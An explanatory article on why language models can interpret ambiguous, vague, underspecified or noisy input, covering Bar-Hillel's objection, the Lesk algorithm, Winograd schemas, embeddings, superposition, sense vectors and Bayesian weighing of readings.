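# Why learned AI systems can process ambiguous input sensibly: learned representations and the generalisation they enable

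## Kinds of unclear input, and why hand-written rules fail on them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people write to them much as they write to each other. People use words with several meanings, make spelling mistakes, write sentences whose grammar allows more than one reading, and ask for a summary without saying how long it should be. The reply usually fits what the person meant, although no programmer wrote rules for interpreting such input. During training, the model learns to do this by developing representations, which are lists of numbers that encode properties of the text. These representations also work on sentences that were not in the training data. Researchers use the term generalisation for good performance on such new inputs.

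In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver sent some two hundred acquaintances a memorandum on machine translation, which discussed how a machine might choose between the meanings of a word. For decades afterwards, researchers relied mostly on dictionaries and hand-written rules. They could not treat unclear wording as a rare exception. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) describes ambiguity and underspecification as fundamental mechanisms of language that can compress it, since a speaker can reuse a short word or leave something out whenever the listener can supply the rest.

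### The kinds of unclear input

An input is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. The most familiar source is a word with several senses, such as "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the sloping ground beside a river. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) test whether two uses of a word are separate senses by joining them in one sentence and checking whether it sounds odd. "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds odd, which is evidence that "serve" has one sense for meals and another for destinations.

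A sentence can also be ambiguous in its structure, even when each word has only one sense. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous text, images and sound, includes the example "I saw the man with the telescope". The speaker used the telescope if "with the telescope" goes with "saw", but the man had it if the phrase goes with "the man". Reference is ambiguous when a pronoun or a name could refer to more than one thing. In "She told him she was leaving", the second "she" could be the woman who spoke or someone else.

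The scope of a word such as "every", "each" or "not" is the part of the sentence it applies to. "Every student did not finish the exam" means that nobody finished if "every" applies to "did not finish", and that some did not finish if "not" applies to "every student finished". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) discusses a practical case, the database question "What activities does each gym offer?", which can mean either a separate list for every gym or the activities that all the gyms share.

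A vague word, unlike an ambiguous one, has a single meaning with an unclear boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of "tall", which names one property even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. The reader has to judge whether a vague word applies to the case at hand, rather than choose between senses.

An underspecified input has one reading but leaves out details needed to act on it. For example, the meaning of "Book me a flight to Paris on Friday" is clear, but nobody can book the flight without knowing where the traveller is leaving from. How much a gap matters depends on the task. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, removed information from task descriptions and counted a gap as critical to the outcome when agents consistently failed without the missing information.

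Noise is accidental damage to an input, as in "Wht time dose the musem open?" An input can also be novel, meaning that the training data contained nothing of its kind. For instance, a sentence may be clear to a person but contain a word coined last week. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *LHAW* treats underspecification as a type of ambiguity, while *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts questions containing words with several senses as underspecified. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adopts a taxonomy that lists typing errors as a subtype of ambiguity. A success rate on "ambiguous requests" can therefore describe quite different abilities across studies. The kinds also combine. For example, "harmful" is ambiguous between physical, emotional and reputational harm, and each of those is vague.

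### What counts as a sensible response

A system responds sensibly to unclear input if it picks the reading a competent person would pick in the same context, keeps the alternatives open when the evidence does not settle the question, and signals its choice when the choice has consequences. Someone who has been asking about riverside paths and then writes "Is the bank steep?" should get an answer about the ground. The request "Send the contract to Alex" remains ambiguous if the address book holds two people called Alex and nothing in the conversation favours either. A system that silently picks one may be right half the time, but it is not responding sensibly, because a misdirected contract does harm that naming the intended recipient or asking would have prevented.

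Comparing a system with a competent person is less useful where competent people disagree. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement for word senses. Three professional lexicographers read hard examples and each chose the right sense from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English. Their agreement was 0.537 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When the researchers merged closely related senses, the experts agreed more often and language models became more accurate. On the finest distinctions, then, competent people often don't agree on a single reading, and the text doesn't justify a system committing firmly to one.

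### Bar-Hillel's argument

The best-known argument that machines cannot handle ambiguity came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early machine translation researcher. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) describes a boy named John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel gives "pen" just two meanings, a writing utensil and an enclosure where small children play. He claims that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out that the sentence is about the enclosure, though any reader with good English sees this at once.

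Bar-Hillel was responding to Weaver's suggestion, in his memorandum, that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. He replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Choosing the right meaning of "pen" here requires knowing the relative sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens. The story doesn't mention these sizes, so reading more of it doesn't help a program. Bar-Hillel also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a rule that chooses a meaning according to which words are nearby must choose the same meaning in both and get one wrong.

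When Bar-Hillel put this argument to colleagues, they usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He dismissed this as a demand for a "universal encyclopedia". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

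Bar-Hillel was right that the correct reading of a sentence can depend on facts the text does not state. His conclusion that no imaginable program could find that reading is weaker, because it assumes that somebody would have to supply the facts and the rules of inference. He did not consider a program that learns regularities about boxes, pens and playpens from millions of pages that mention them, an approach nobody could have tried in 1960.

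### The Lesk algorithm

In 1986 the computer scientist Michael Lesk tried using an ordinary dictionary to identify the sense in which a word is used. A dictionary defines each sense in a short text, called a gloss, which often contains words that also appear near the word when people use it in that sense. The simplified form of his algorithm counts how many words of the sentence occur in each sense's gloss and returns the sense with the highest count.

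*Semantic Structures*, a set of lecture slides by Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024), applies the method to "bank" in the sentence "We guarantee that your bank deposits will cover future costs." One gloss, "a financial institution that accepts deposits and channels the money into lending activities", shares two words with the sentence, "that" and "deposits". The other, "sloping land (especially the slope beside a body of water)", shares none, so the algorithm correctly returns the financial institution.

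The sentence "I went to the bank to deposit money" looks even easier. *Sample usage for wsd*, a documentation page for the popular software toolkit NLTK, runs the algorithm on it with the ten senses that WordNet lists for the noun "bank". The algorithm wrongly chooses the money-box sense, "a container (usually with a slot in the top) for keeping money at home".

| Sense of "bank" | Words its gloss shares with the sentence | Count |
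|---|---|---|
| Financial institution | the, money | 2 |
| Slope in the turn of a road | the, to | 2 |
| Money box | the, money | 2 |
| Sloping land beside water | the | 1 |
| Each of the other six senses | at most "the" | 0 or 1 |

Three senses tie, because "deposit" in the sentence does not match "deposits" in the gloss, and "the" and "to" count as much as "money". The result then depends on how the program breaks ties. The version in Tan and Milajevs's *Source code for nltk.wsd* keeps the tied sense that WordNet lists first, so for the same sentence it returns the financial institution, which is right only because of the order of the entries.

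A programmer can fix this example. Ignoring words like "the" and "to" removes the road slope from the tie, and treating "deposit" and "deposits" as one word puts the financial institution ahead. Neither fix helps with Bar-Hillel's sentence. His two glosses of "pen" share no words with the story about John, so both senses score zero, and a program that falls back on the sense listed first returns the writing utensil. A longer gloss for the playpen might mention toys, but the program would still choose the wrong sense in "The inkstand was in the pen", since a full definition of a writing pen would probably mention inkstands.

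### How readings multiply

The number of possible readings multiplies with each ambiguous word. A sentence containing ten words with two senses each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of senses. Bar-Hillel similarly estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence had a few tens of thousands of possible translations. He also warned that partial success could be misleading. If a program settled sixteen of the twenty words and left four with three renderings each, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings would remain, but he expected choosing among them to take many times the effort already spent.

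Structure adds its own factor. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, start from the instruction "Put the block in the box on the table". Either the block is already in the box and goes on the table, or the block goes into a box that stands on the table. Adding "in the kitchen" raises the number of structures from two to five, and a fourth phrase of this kind raises it to fourteen. The sequence follows the Catalan numbers, for which course notes from Simon Fraser University give the formula

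Cat(n) = (2n choose n) − (2n choose n − 1),

where n is here the number of prepositional phrases. For n = 3 this is 20 − 15 = 5, and for n = 10 it is already 16,796. Structures and senses combine: a sentence with fourteen structures and five two-sense words has up to 14 × 32 = 448 readings, fewer if some senses fit only some of the structures.

Real sentences, not just contrived ones, can have this many structures. Church and Patil ran a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structures a sentence can have, on about 500 sentences from businesspeople who believed they were typing to a computer. Almost 2% of the sentences had 300 or more structures. One 22-word request for the total costs of each product had 958, and presumably its writer noticed only the intended one.

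Grammar alone cannot determine which of these many structures is intended. "I bought the shirt with pockets" and "I washed the shirt with soap", two examples from the Simon Fraser notes, consist of the same sequence of word types, yet "with pockets" describes the shirt and "with soap" describes the washing. To get both right, a rule-writer has to record that shirts have pockets and that soap washes things, and then do the same for every other pair of objects. Each new grammatical rule that lets the parser cover more sentences also tends to add structures to the sentences it already covered, which makes choosing the right one harder.

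### Winograd schemas

Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned this dependence on background knowledge into a test. He modelled it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" are the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the other conditions: both sentences must sound natural, and neither simple word association nor the basic meaning of the nouns may give the answer away. Levesque's first example, about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, depends on knowing how containers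 work.

The paired design guards against crude tricks. The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as always choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun gets exactly half the answers right on average. People score about 95%. Six systems entered the only competition, held in 2016, and the best answered 58% of its 60 pronoun questions correctly. Most of the entrants had built in only the knowledge that the published examples required, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones, which illustrates Bar-Hillel's point.

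Language models then reached high scores on the test within a year. One scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another scored 90.1% that November. Few researchers concluded that the models had commonsense reasoning. Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who had developed the challenge with Levesque, report that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by simple association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Association favours the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Other researchers attributed the high scores to lax scoring and relevant material in the models' training data, and the scores dropped significantly when they corrected for such problems. A larger successor, WinoGrande, was harder at first. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites 94% for people and 79.1% for the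 best model in the original paper, and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, but Kocijan and colleagues consider many of WinoGrande's sentences flawed. A correct choice of referent is therefore weak evidence about how a system made the choice, so later research also looks inside the models and alters their inputs in controlled ways.

### The basic parts of a language model

The gap in performance between hand-written rules and language models is now large. Programs trained on sentences that people had labelled with word senses scored around 79–83% on the standard English test for years. Philippov and colleagues found that the best language models of 2026, which were given no hand-written rules for words such as "bank" or "pen", come close to 95% on a corrected version. Some of that difference comes from the correction, which changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items, and the models also had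 the advantage of choosing from a list of senses.

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. On entering the network every token becomes an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. A vector can also be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. To compare two vectors u and v, researchers often use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the arrows and ignores their lengths:

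cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1, vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), the result is 4/5 = 0.8. Training tends to give words with related meanings similar vectors.

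The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises the vector at every position. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has two main parts. One is attention, which adds information from other tokens to a token's representation. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the token's representation. In "The box was in the pen", this can add information from "box" and "in" to the representation of "pen". In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

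The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's representation separately. After the last layer, the model converts the representation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine these computations, start out random, so the probabilities are useless before training. The first stage of training, called pretraining, repeatedly runs the model on real text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining needs no labels for word senses, sentence structures or referents.

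A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually also on judgements of which of several responses is better. This fine-tuning changes the weights again. According to teaching material from Vassar College (2025), pretraining sets the weights, whereas prompting changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes the text. When somebody types an ambiguous sentence, the model can use only those fixed weights and the text in its context to work out what the sentence means.

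## How training on human text builds representations of meaning

A language model's embeddings start out random, so whatever they encode about meaning has to come from the training text. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth argued that the words people use around a word reveal what it means. The distributional hypothesis is the more general claim that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, someone who reads "she poured the tovil into two glasses" and "too much tovil gives me a headache" will guess that tovil is an alcoholic drink, although neither sentence defines it.

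### Arbitrary symbols and learned vectors

Hand-written systems usually treated words as arbitrary symbols. "Cat" might be word number 2,041 in a program's list and "kitten" number 17,356, and neither number reflects the word's meaning. As a vector, each word has a 1 in its own position and a 0 everywhere else, so the cosine similarity between any two different words is 0, and "cat" is no closer to "kitten" than to "carburettor". A program that counts word sequences can learn that "purred" often follows "the cat", but this teaches it nothing about what follows "the kitten".

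With learned embeddings, what a model learns about one word carries over to similar words. Suppose training gives "cat" the vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and "kitten" the vector (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The later layers compute with these vectors rather than with the words' positions in the vocabulary. When training adjusts the layers' weights to make "purred" more likely after "the cat", "purred" also becomes more likely after "the kitten", because the two vectors are nearly the same.

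### Why predicting words makes their vectors similar

The similarity follows from the way a model makes its predictions. At the last step, the model has condensed the text so far into a vector h, and it also has an output vector for each word (treating tokens as whole words for simplicity). It scores every word w by the dot product w · h and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp(w · h) / Σ exp(v · h),

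where the sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary. If the next word in the training text is "kitten", the adjustment moves the vector of "kitten" towards h and moves the vectors of the other words away, most of all those the model wrongly expected. People write both "cat" and "kitten" after "the vet examined the" and "she stroked the". Training therefore pulls both vectors in the same directions. It also draws together the vectors of contexts that have the same continuations.

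*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes the result mathematically. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, containing a 1 if the word ever follows the context and a 0 if it never does. The paper then subtracts each column's average, so if four words out of ten can follow a context, those four get 0.6 and the other six get −0.4. A model never builds this table, but its trained vectors approximate a factorisation of it, which breaks the table into simpler patterns ordered by strength. In a small example with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is...", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals and the next separated mammals from other animals. The model also learns the stronger patterns first. The proof assumes that every context has its own freely adjustable vector and that vectors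 have at least as many entries as there are words. Real models don't satisfy these assumptions, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't predict their exact vectors.

Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn a single vector per word using only how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant quantity is how far this frequency departs from chance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure it as

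M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j occur together. If each word has a frequency of 0.01, chance predicts 0.0001 for the pair. An actual value of 0.0003 gives M = 0.0002/0.0002 = 1, whereas two unrelated words get 0. Words close together in WordNet's hierarchy of categories tend to have positive values, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that the average falls quickly towards zero as the distance grows.

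The months of the year show how precisely such statistics can shape vectors. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry arranges their vectors in a circle. They found the circle both in simple word vectors and inside large language models. When they removed every sentence that mentions two months, the circle remained as long as the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They explain this by the time of year affecting how often many other words are used. For instance, "snow" occurs with both "December" and "January", which makes the two months' vectors similar even if no sentence contains both. The evidence about a word's meaning is therefore spread over much of the vocabulary.

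### Features as directions

A distributed representation encodes each property across many numbers, and each number helps encode many properties. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the vector space, so that the dot product of a word's vector with that direction measures how strongly the word has the feature. The best-known evidence for this is that subtracting the vector of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that this works even when researchers remove the word pairs involved, such as king–queen and man–woman, from the training text.

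A network can encode more features than its vectors have numbers by giving the features directions that are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. If the directions had to be exactly at right angles, a vector of 1,000 numbers could encode only 1,000 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, some of which arranged their features like the corners of a pentagon.

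Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, but a network can represent five features there by pointing their directions to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If one feature is active with strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network subtracts a threshold of 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each then gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and wrongly appears active.

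Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how toy networks pack features more tightly as the features become rarer. Text suits this because a sentence about mortgages is unrelated to most of the other topics a model must represent. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for many directions that interfere much less than the pentagon's.

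It is harder to establish how far this picture fits large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* itself says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on which features the researcher lists, how much error they tolerate and how they read the features out. Overlap between features is also not always a drawback. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a fairly small set of features with human ratings and found that related features overlap in meaningful ways, so the angle between two features' directions can encode how they are related.

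### The single vector of an ambiguous word

An ambiguous word has only one embedding for all its senses. Take a space with two dimensions in which money = (1, 0), river = (0, 1) and bank = (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarities are simply the dot products:

cos(bank, money) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

cos(bank, river) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The vectors for "money" and "river" have a similarity of 0, but the vector for "bank" is close to both. It equals 0.8 × money + 0.6 × river, so it preserves both senses.

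Real word vectors behave in roughly this way, as Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They imagine somebody going through a corpus and replacing each "bank" with one of two new words, bank₁ for the financial institution and bank₂ for the riverside. If the new words occur f₁ and f₂ times, then

v(bank) ≈ α v(bank₁) + β v(bank₂), with α = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂/(f₁ + f₂).

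The proof starts from a simplified model of text in which a slowly changing topic makes some words more likely than others. In this model, one can approximate a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying the same linear transformation for every word. For "bank", this average is the sum of the averages for its financial and riverside uses, each weighted by its share of occurrences. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "bank" is approximately the same weighted sum of the vectors for its two senses.

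If "bank" occurs 4,000 times in the financial sense and 3,000 times in the riverside sense, the weights are 4/7 and 3/7. The weighted sum of the money and river vectors is then (0.57, 0.43), which points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.6). If 99% of the occurrences were financial, the vector would be (0.99, 0.01), and its similarity to the riverside sense would be only about 0.01. The embedding alone therefore represents a rare sense only weakly.

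To test the formula, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words into invented words with two known "senses", trained vectors for them and compared these with the sums predicted by the formula. For GloVe vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000, when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. Another embedding method scored 0.72 with 1,000 pairs. For real ambiguous words, the researchers built sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The word's own vector had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest combination of its sense vectors, whereas a random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.1 against three random senses.

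The researchers could also recover a word's senses from its vector alone. They searched for about 2,000 shared directions that could be combined, at most five at a time, to approximate each word's vector. For "tie", one direction lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third near "wires" and "cables". A fifth lay near "operatic" and "soprano", a kind of mistake the method often made in its last one or two directions. When the method picked a word's true senses from a list of 20, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as non-native speakers of English.

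These results concern vectors that stay the same in every sentence. Such a vector represents several senses but cannot indicate which one a writer meant. In a transformer, the later layers change the vector to fit the context.

### What people's responses add to the text

A corpus also shows how people resolved unclear language. If someone asks online "Is the bank open on Saturday?" and gets the reply "Yes, but only for withdrawals", the reply shows that the other person took "bank" in the financial sense. A model predicts that reply better if its representation of the question encodes that sense. A correction such as "No, I meant the other Alex" shows both the misreading and the intended meaning, and a paraphrase often replaces an ambiguous word with a clear one.

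Translators often have to choose one sense of an ambiguous word, because the other language may have a different word for each sense. For the English word "bank", German uses "Bank" for the financial institution and "Ufer" for the side of a river. Someone translating Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen" into French has to write either "stylo", for the writing pen, or "parc", for the playpen. The translation reflects the translator's knowledge of the sizes of boxes and pens, even though neither text mentions size.

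During pretraining, the model learns to predict all of this as ordinary text. But people also misread each other, and their replies follow common readings more often than rare ones. Finding this evidence in the data doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from it and how much comes from ordinary prose.

### An experiment with artificial ambiguous words

Ambiguous words might make a language harder to learn, since each one's vector has to represent several senses. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* tested this by adding ambiguity to the training text. The text came from two collections with simple, everyday vocabulary, one of 1.9 million documents of cooking recipes and the other of 2.1 million short children's stories written by a language model. The researchers made artificial homonyms, words with two unrelated senses, by merging pairs of words with very dissimilar vectors.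 "Structure" and "marmalade", for example, became "structalade". They also merged similar words to make artificial hypernyms, general words that cover more specific ones. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", and is underspecified because it leaves open which fruit the writer means.

Each modified corpus contained between 1 and 50 new words of one type, which replaced either all occurrences of the original words or half of them. Including the two unmodified corpora, there were 50 training sets. The researchers trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch on each. The models had six layers and represented each token with 384 numbers.

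Replacing all occurrences made the models more accurate at predicting the next token, and the gain was significant with 20 or more new words. Replacing half made no significant difference. The gains closely followed the fall in the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. A model trained on "papango" no longer has to predict whether the next word in a recipe is "mango" or "papaya". The new words also consist of several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict from the first. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ambiguity did little overall harm than that it improves models.

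The models were still less accurate on batches of text containing artificial homonyms than on batches without them. Accuracy did not drop on batches containing artificial hypernyms, and it was higher there than on other batches when the hypernyms had completely replaced the original words.

The researchers also looked for traces of ambiguity in the weights by measuring the entropy of the weight matrices. Entropy is low when a few directions dominate a matrix's effect and high when many matter about equally. In the first matrix of the MLPs, entropy rose with the number of new words, mostly in the middle layers. The rise was significant only for the recipes, and the researchers describe the result as preliminary. It occurred for both homonyms and hypernyms, so it isn't a specific sign of ambiguity. The embeddings showed no comparable change.

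Finally, the researchers compared the activations for "This is another structalade, like the other one" with those for the same sentence ending in "the other marmalade". The second ending moved the representation at the end of the sentence towards that of a sentence about marmalade, again mainly in the middle layers. Hypernyms such as "papango" showed no such movement. This suggests that the models resolved the ambiguity of "structalade" but left "papango" general. However, the presence of the word "marmalade" could account for some of the movement, and "mango" and "papango" may have been too similar from the start for any movement to show. The study covers only small models, narrow corpora and ambiguity in single words, so it does not show how large models learn from ordinary text or from sentences that can be parsed in several ways.

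### Whether word statistics amount to meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much it is trained on. In their 2020 thought experiment, also discussed in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), an extremely intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people talking. It learns the statistical patterns of their English but has never encountered the things they talk about. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) explains that, on their view, meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate about something outside language, so a learner with access only to words cannot acquire it.

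One reply, made in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), is that people who understood the language produced the text, so its patterns already reflect meaning. The paper adds that most people use words like "bacteria" and "nicotine" competently with only a vague idea of what counts as either, which suggests that requiring a direct link to the things themselves is too strict. The first point explains why text is informative, but it doesn't show that a model acquires the writers' relation to the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the corpus contains the products of human experience, but argues that the model exploits them without having any such experience. On this view, models succeed on subjects that people have written about often, accurately and consistently. The dispute therefore has practical relevance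 whichever definition of understanding one prefers, because this view predicts where a model's interpretations should become unreliable.

An older objection was that statistics could not even reveal grammar. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but presumably neither had ever occurred, so he argued that any statistical model would reject both equally. This is true of a program that only counts whole sequences, but a model that represents similar words with similar vectors can apply what it has learned from other adjectives, nouns and verbs. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, review tests that compare verb forms after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave the grammatical form the higher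 probability in all but a few cases. They also cite studies in which models had mastered a grammatical form but failed to understand what sentences using it implied, so success with grammar doesn't establish that a model understands meaning.

Comparing human and model concepts gives more direct evidence. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models of the time could learn much about emotion from language alone, but knew less than people about sensation and movement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 language models on two tasks that cognitive scientists had used to study which properties people associate with a concept. For abstract concepts, the models showed large and consistent differences from people in how much they drew on physical, emotional and social experience. Yet the study also found internal features related to these kinds of experience in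 Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore encode something about how people experience a concept but leave it out when describing the concept.

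## Why learning to predict means learning to weigh interpretations

The words likely to follow "bank" depend on which sense the writer meant, and the word's embedding cannot determine that. It follows from elementary probability theory that predicting the next token accurately requires weighing the possible readings. The same argument applies to the possible structures of a sentence and the possible referents of a pronoun.

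### Prediction as a weighted sum over readings

Let z be the hidden reading of a text, such as the sense in which somebody used "bank". A model receives the words but not z. If z affects what people write next, the probability of the next token is

P(next | context) = Σ P(next | z, context) × P(z | context),

where the sum runs over all possible readings. The first factor is the probability of the token if z is the right reading. The second is the posterior, the probability that z is the right reading given everything in the context. Each reading contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the reading is.

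This formula describes the text rather than the model, but training pushes the model's predictions towards it. Pretraining minimises average surprisal, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If P is the true distribution of next tokens and Q is the model's, then

average surprisal = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the next token, which no model can reduce. The KL divergence measures how far Q is from P, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The best possible predictor therefore outputs exactly the weighted sum.

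Suppose that, before we consider the rest of the sentence, "bank" has a probability of 0.8 of meaning a financial bank and 0.2 of meaning a riverbank. These probabilities are called priors. The sentence also contains "fishing", which has a probability of 0.001 if the sentence is about a financial bank and 0.05 if it is about a riverbank. These are called likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood for the same meaning, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

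| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of "fishing" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.07 |
| River | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.93 |

The word "fishing" raises the probability of the river reading from 0.2 to about 0.93 because it is 50 times as likely under that reading as under the financial one. If the prior had been 0.001, the same word would have raised it only to about 0.05, so a reading with a low enough prior stays unlikely despite the evidence. The updated probabilities then change the prediction of the next word. If "muddy" has a probability of 0.02 under the river reading and 0.0001 under the financial one, then with the 0.2 prior its weighted average probability is about 0.004 without the evidence from "fishing" and about 0.019 with it.

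A model predicts less accurately if it ignores evidence or gives it too much weight. If the next word is always "muddy" under the river reading and always "closed" under the financial one, a model that gives "muddy" the correct probability of 0.926 has an average surprisal of 0.38 bits. A model that ignores "fishing" and stays at 0.2 averages 2.17 bits. One that jumps to 0.999 averages 0.74 bits, because it is badly wrong in the 7% of cases where the writer meant the financial bank. Training therefore penalises a model for dropping the less likely reading too early.

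### Behaving like Bayes' rule and computing it

The argument shows that a good predictor must behave as if it tracked the posterior, but not that the network calculates one. A program that stored a table of the right probabilities for every context would make the same predictions without representing senses. Such a table is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ contexts of ten tokens. A network therefore needs something more compact. It might keep a running estimate of the probability of each reading, or it might use a collection of rules about the last few tokens, which may be nearly as accurate.

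The text also doesn't determine what z is. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, so training cannot favour one over another. If two readings of a sentence always lead to the same continuations, training does not reward a model for distinguishing them.

To establish that a network computes with posteriors, researchers therefore have to find the posterior in its representations and show that changing it changes the network's predictions. This evidence would not settle whether the network arrives at the posterior by applying Bayes' rule.

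### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for posteriors in small transformers. (The residual stream is the series of vectors that the layers revise at each position.) They trained the networks on artificial sequences from hidden Markov models, or HMMs. An HMM moves between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can calculate how probable each hidden state is. The researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state. When a token x arrives, the observer updates the belief state η by

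η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

The matrix T(x) contains the probability, for each pair of states, of emitting x while moving from the first to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. This is the same calculation as in the "bank" example, except that the hidden state can change at every step.

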